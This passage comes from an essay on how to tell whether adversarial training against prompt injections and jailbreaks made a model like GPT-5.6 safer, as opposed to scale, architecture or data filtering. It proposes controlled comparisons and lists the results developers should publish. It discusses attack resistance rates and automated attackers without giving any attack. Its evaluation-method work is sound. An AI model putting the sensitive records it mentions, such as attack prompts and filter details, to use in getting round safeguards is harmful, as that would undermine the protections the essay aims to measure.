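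Filtering the pretraining data may also change how well later safety training works. Meta deliberately left toxic material in Llama 2's pretraining data, partly so that the model could recognise hate speech. It observed that models pretrained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer safety examples later to reach a reasonable standard. If that holds generally, filtering could make a base model safer but safety training less efficient. To separate the effects, researchers would have to compare four models: filtered and unfiltered data, each with and without adversarial training. They would have to pretrain twice, which they can afford only with fairly small models, and the results may not carry over to large ones.

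Architecture is even harder to isolate. Llama 2's experiment varied the amount of safety data, and Ganguli's team varied model size and safety measures, so neither tests whether one architecture is easier to protect than another. To test that, researchers would have to pretrain two architectures with the same data and amount of computation, then give both the same safety training. Companies have little reason to do this, because they usually adopt a new architecture to train a better model for the same money.

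### An argument from GPT-5.6

Without a controlled experiment, researchers can still check whether a model improved more against the attacks it was trained on than against others. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections written by GPT-Red. In OpenAI's tests, the model resisted prompt injections better than earlier models did, but it was no harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.5. A larger model or better pretraining data should have helped against both kinds of attack, so the injection training seems the likelier cause.

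Economists use a similar method, called difference in differences, when they can't run an experiment:

*estimated effect = change in what the training targeted − change in something similar that it did not target*

The subtraction removes any cause that affects both equally. For GPT-5.6, this assumes that resistance to injections and to jailbreaks would have changed by the same amount without the new training.

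It is doubtful that other improvements to a model affect its resistance to prompt injections and jailbreaks equally. To resist an injection, a model has to keep track of who gave which instruction, often over a long task. A more capable model may do this better without having seen any attacks. Keeping track of instructions helps less against a jailbreak, where the dangerous request comes from the user. OpenAI credits training in step-by-step reasoning with helping its models resist attempts to get around their rules, and that training could also help more against one kind of attack than the other.

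The measurements don't match well either. OpenAI gives no GPT-5.5 score for its harder injection test, so the rise in that score since GPT-5.4 covers two releases, while the jailbreak comparison covers one. The jailbreak test is also so hard that it could hide a moderate improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly improved on Gray Swan's injections, so the size of its improvement against injections is uncertain.

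Terra, a smaller model in the GPT-5.6 family, resisted 94.6% of attacks on the harder injection test, while the larger Sol resisted 91.0%. This counts against scale as the main explanation, but the models may have been trained differently, and a difference of under four points could be chance.

A developer could get much stronger evidence of the effect by choosing at random which attacks to train the model on. Suppose it has 20 types of attack, trains the model on ten of them and then tests it on all 20. The base model, its size and its other training are the same for both halves, so they could not explain a larger improvement on the ten used in training. Training on some attacks may also help against others, in which case the difference between the halves would understate the total benefit.

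### The records a developer would have to publish

Developers publish too little for outsiders to make these comparisons. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which scores companies on openness, gave OpenAI a point for describing how it filtered harmful data for GPT-4. OpenAI got no point on whether it disclosed adding artificial data, because it had withheld details of how it built the dataset.

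To show how much adversarial training contributed to a new model's safety, a developer would have to publish:

- failure rates for the old and new models on the same prompts, with the number of failures and attempts, the grader and the settings
- the same results for checkpoints from just before and just after the training on attacks
- results from a control run with the same amount of other training but no attacks
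- results for the new base model with the old safety training, and for the old base model with the new
- what changed in the architecture, size, training computation and pretraining data, including any filtering
- how many attacks the training used, where they came from, and how much they overlap with the test
- how often each version refuses harmless requests
- how much the results vary between repeated training runs

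Comparisons between models need to account for any standing instructions the models were given. In its test of whether a model damages a user's files, OpenAI used to give its models extra instructions to be careful, but it trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them. If it tested the older models with those instructions and GPT-5.6 without them, the difference in scores partly reflects the instructions.

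Most of this comparison wouldn't require new pretraining. A company that releases a new model already has both base models and has tested two of the four combinations. The other two need only post-training, although that takes a lot of computation if the company uses as much on an automated attacker as OpenAI did on GPT-Red. It could run the comparison on the smallest model in a family instead, but the largest might behave differently.

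If the developer applies the new training to the old base model but reuses attacks found against the new model, the old model may learn little from them. The new training would then seem less effective on the old base than it is. The attacker should therefore get the same budget to find attacks against each model, as in testing.

Some of the records would help attackers, particularly the prompts and the details of the filters. A company could publish the totals and let an outside organisation check them against the full records. It has less reason to withhold the failure rates from before and after training, which show how well the training worked but not how to get around it.
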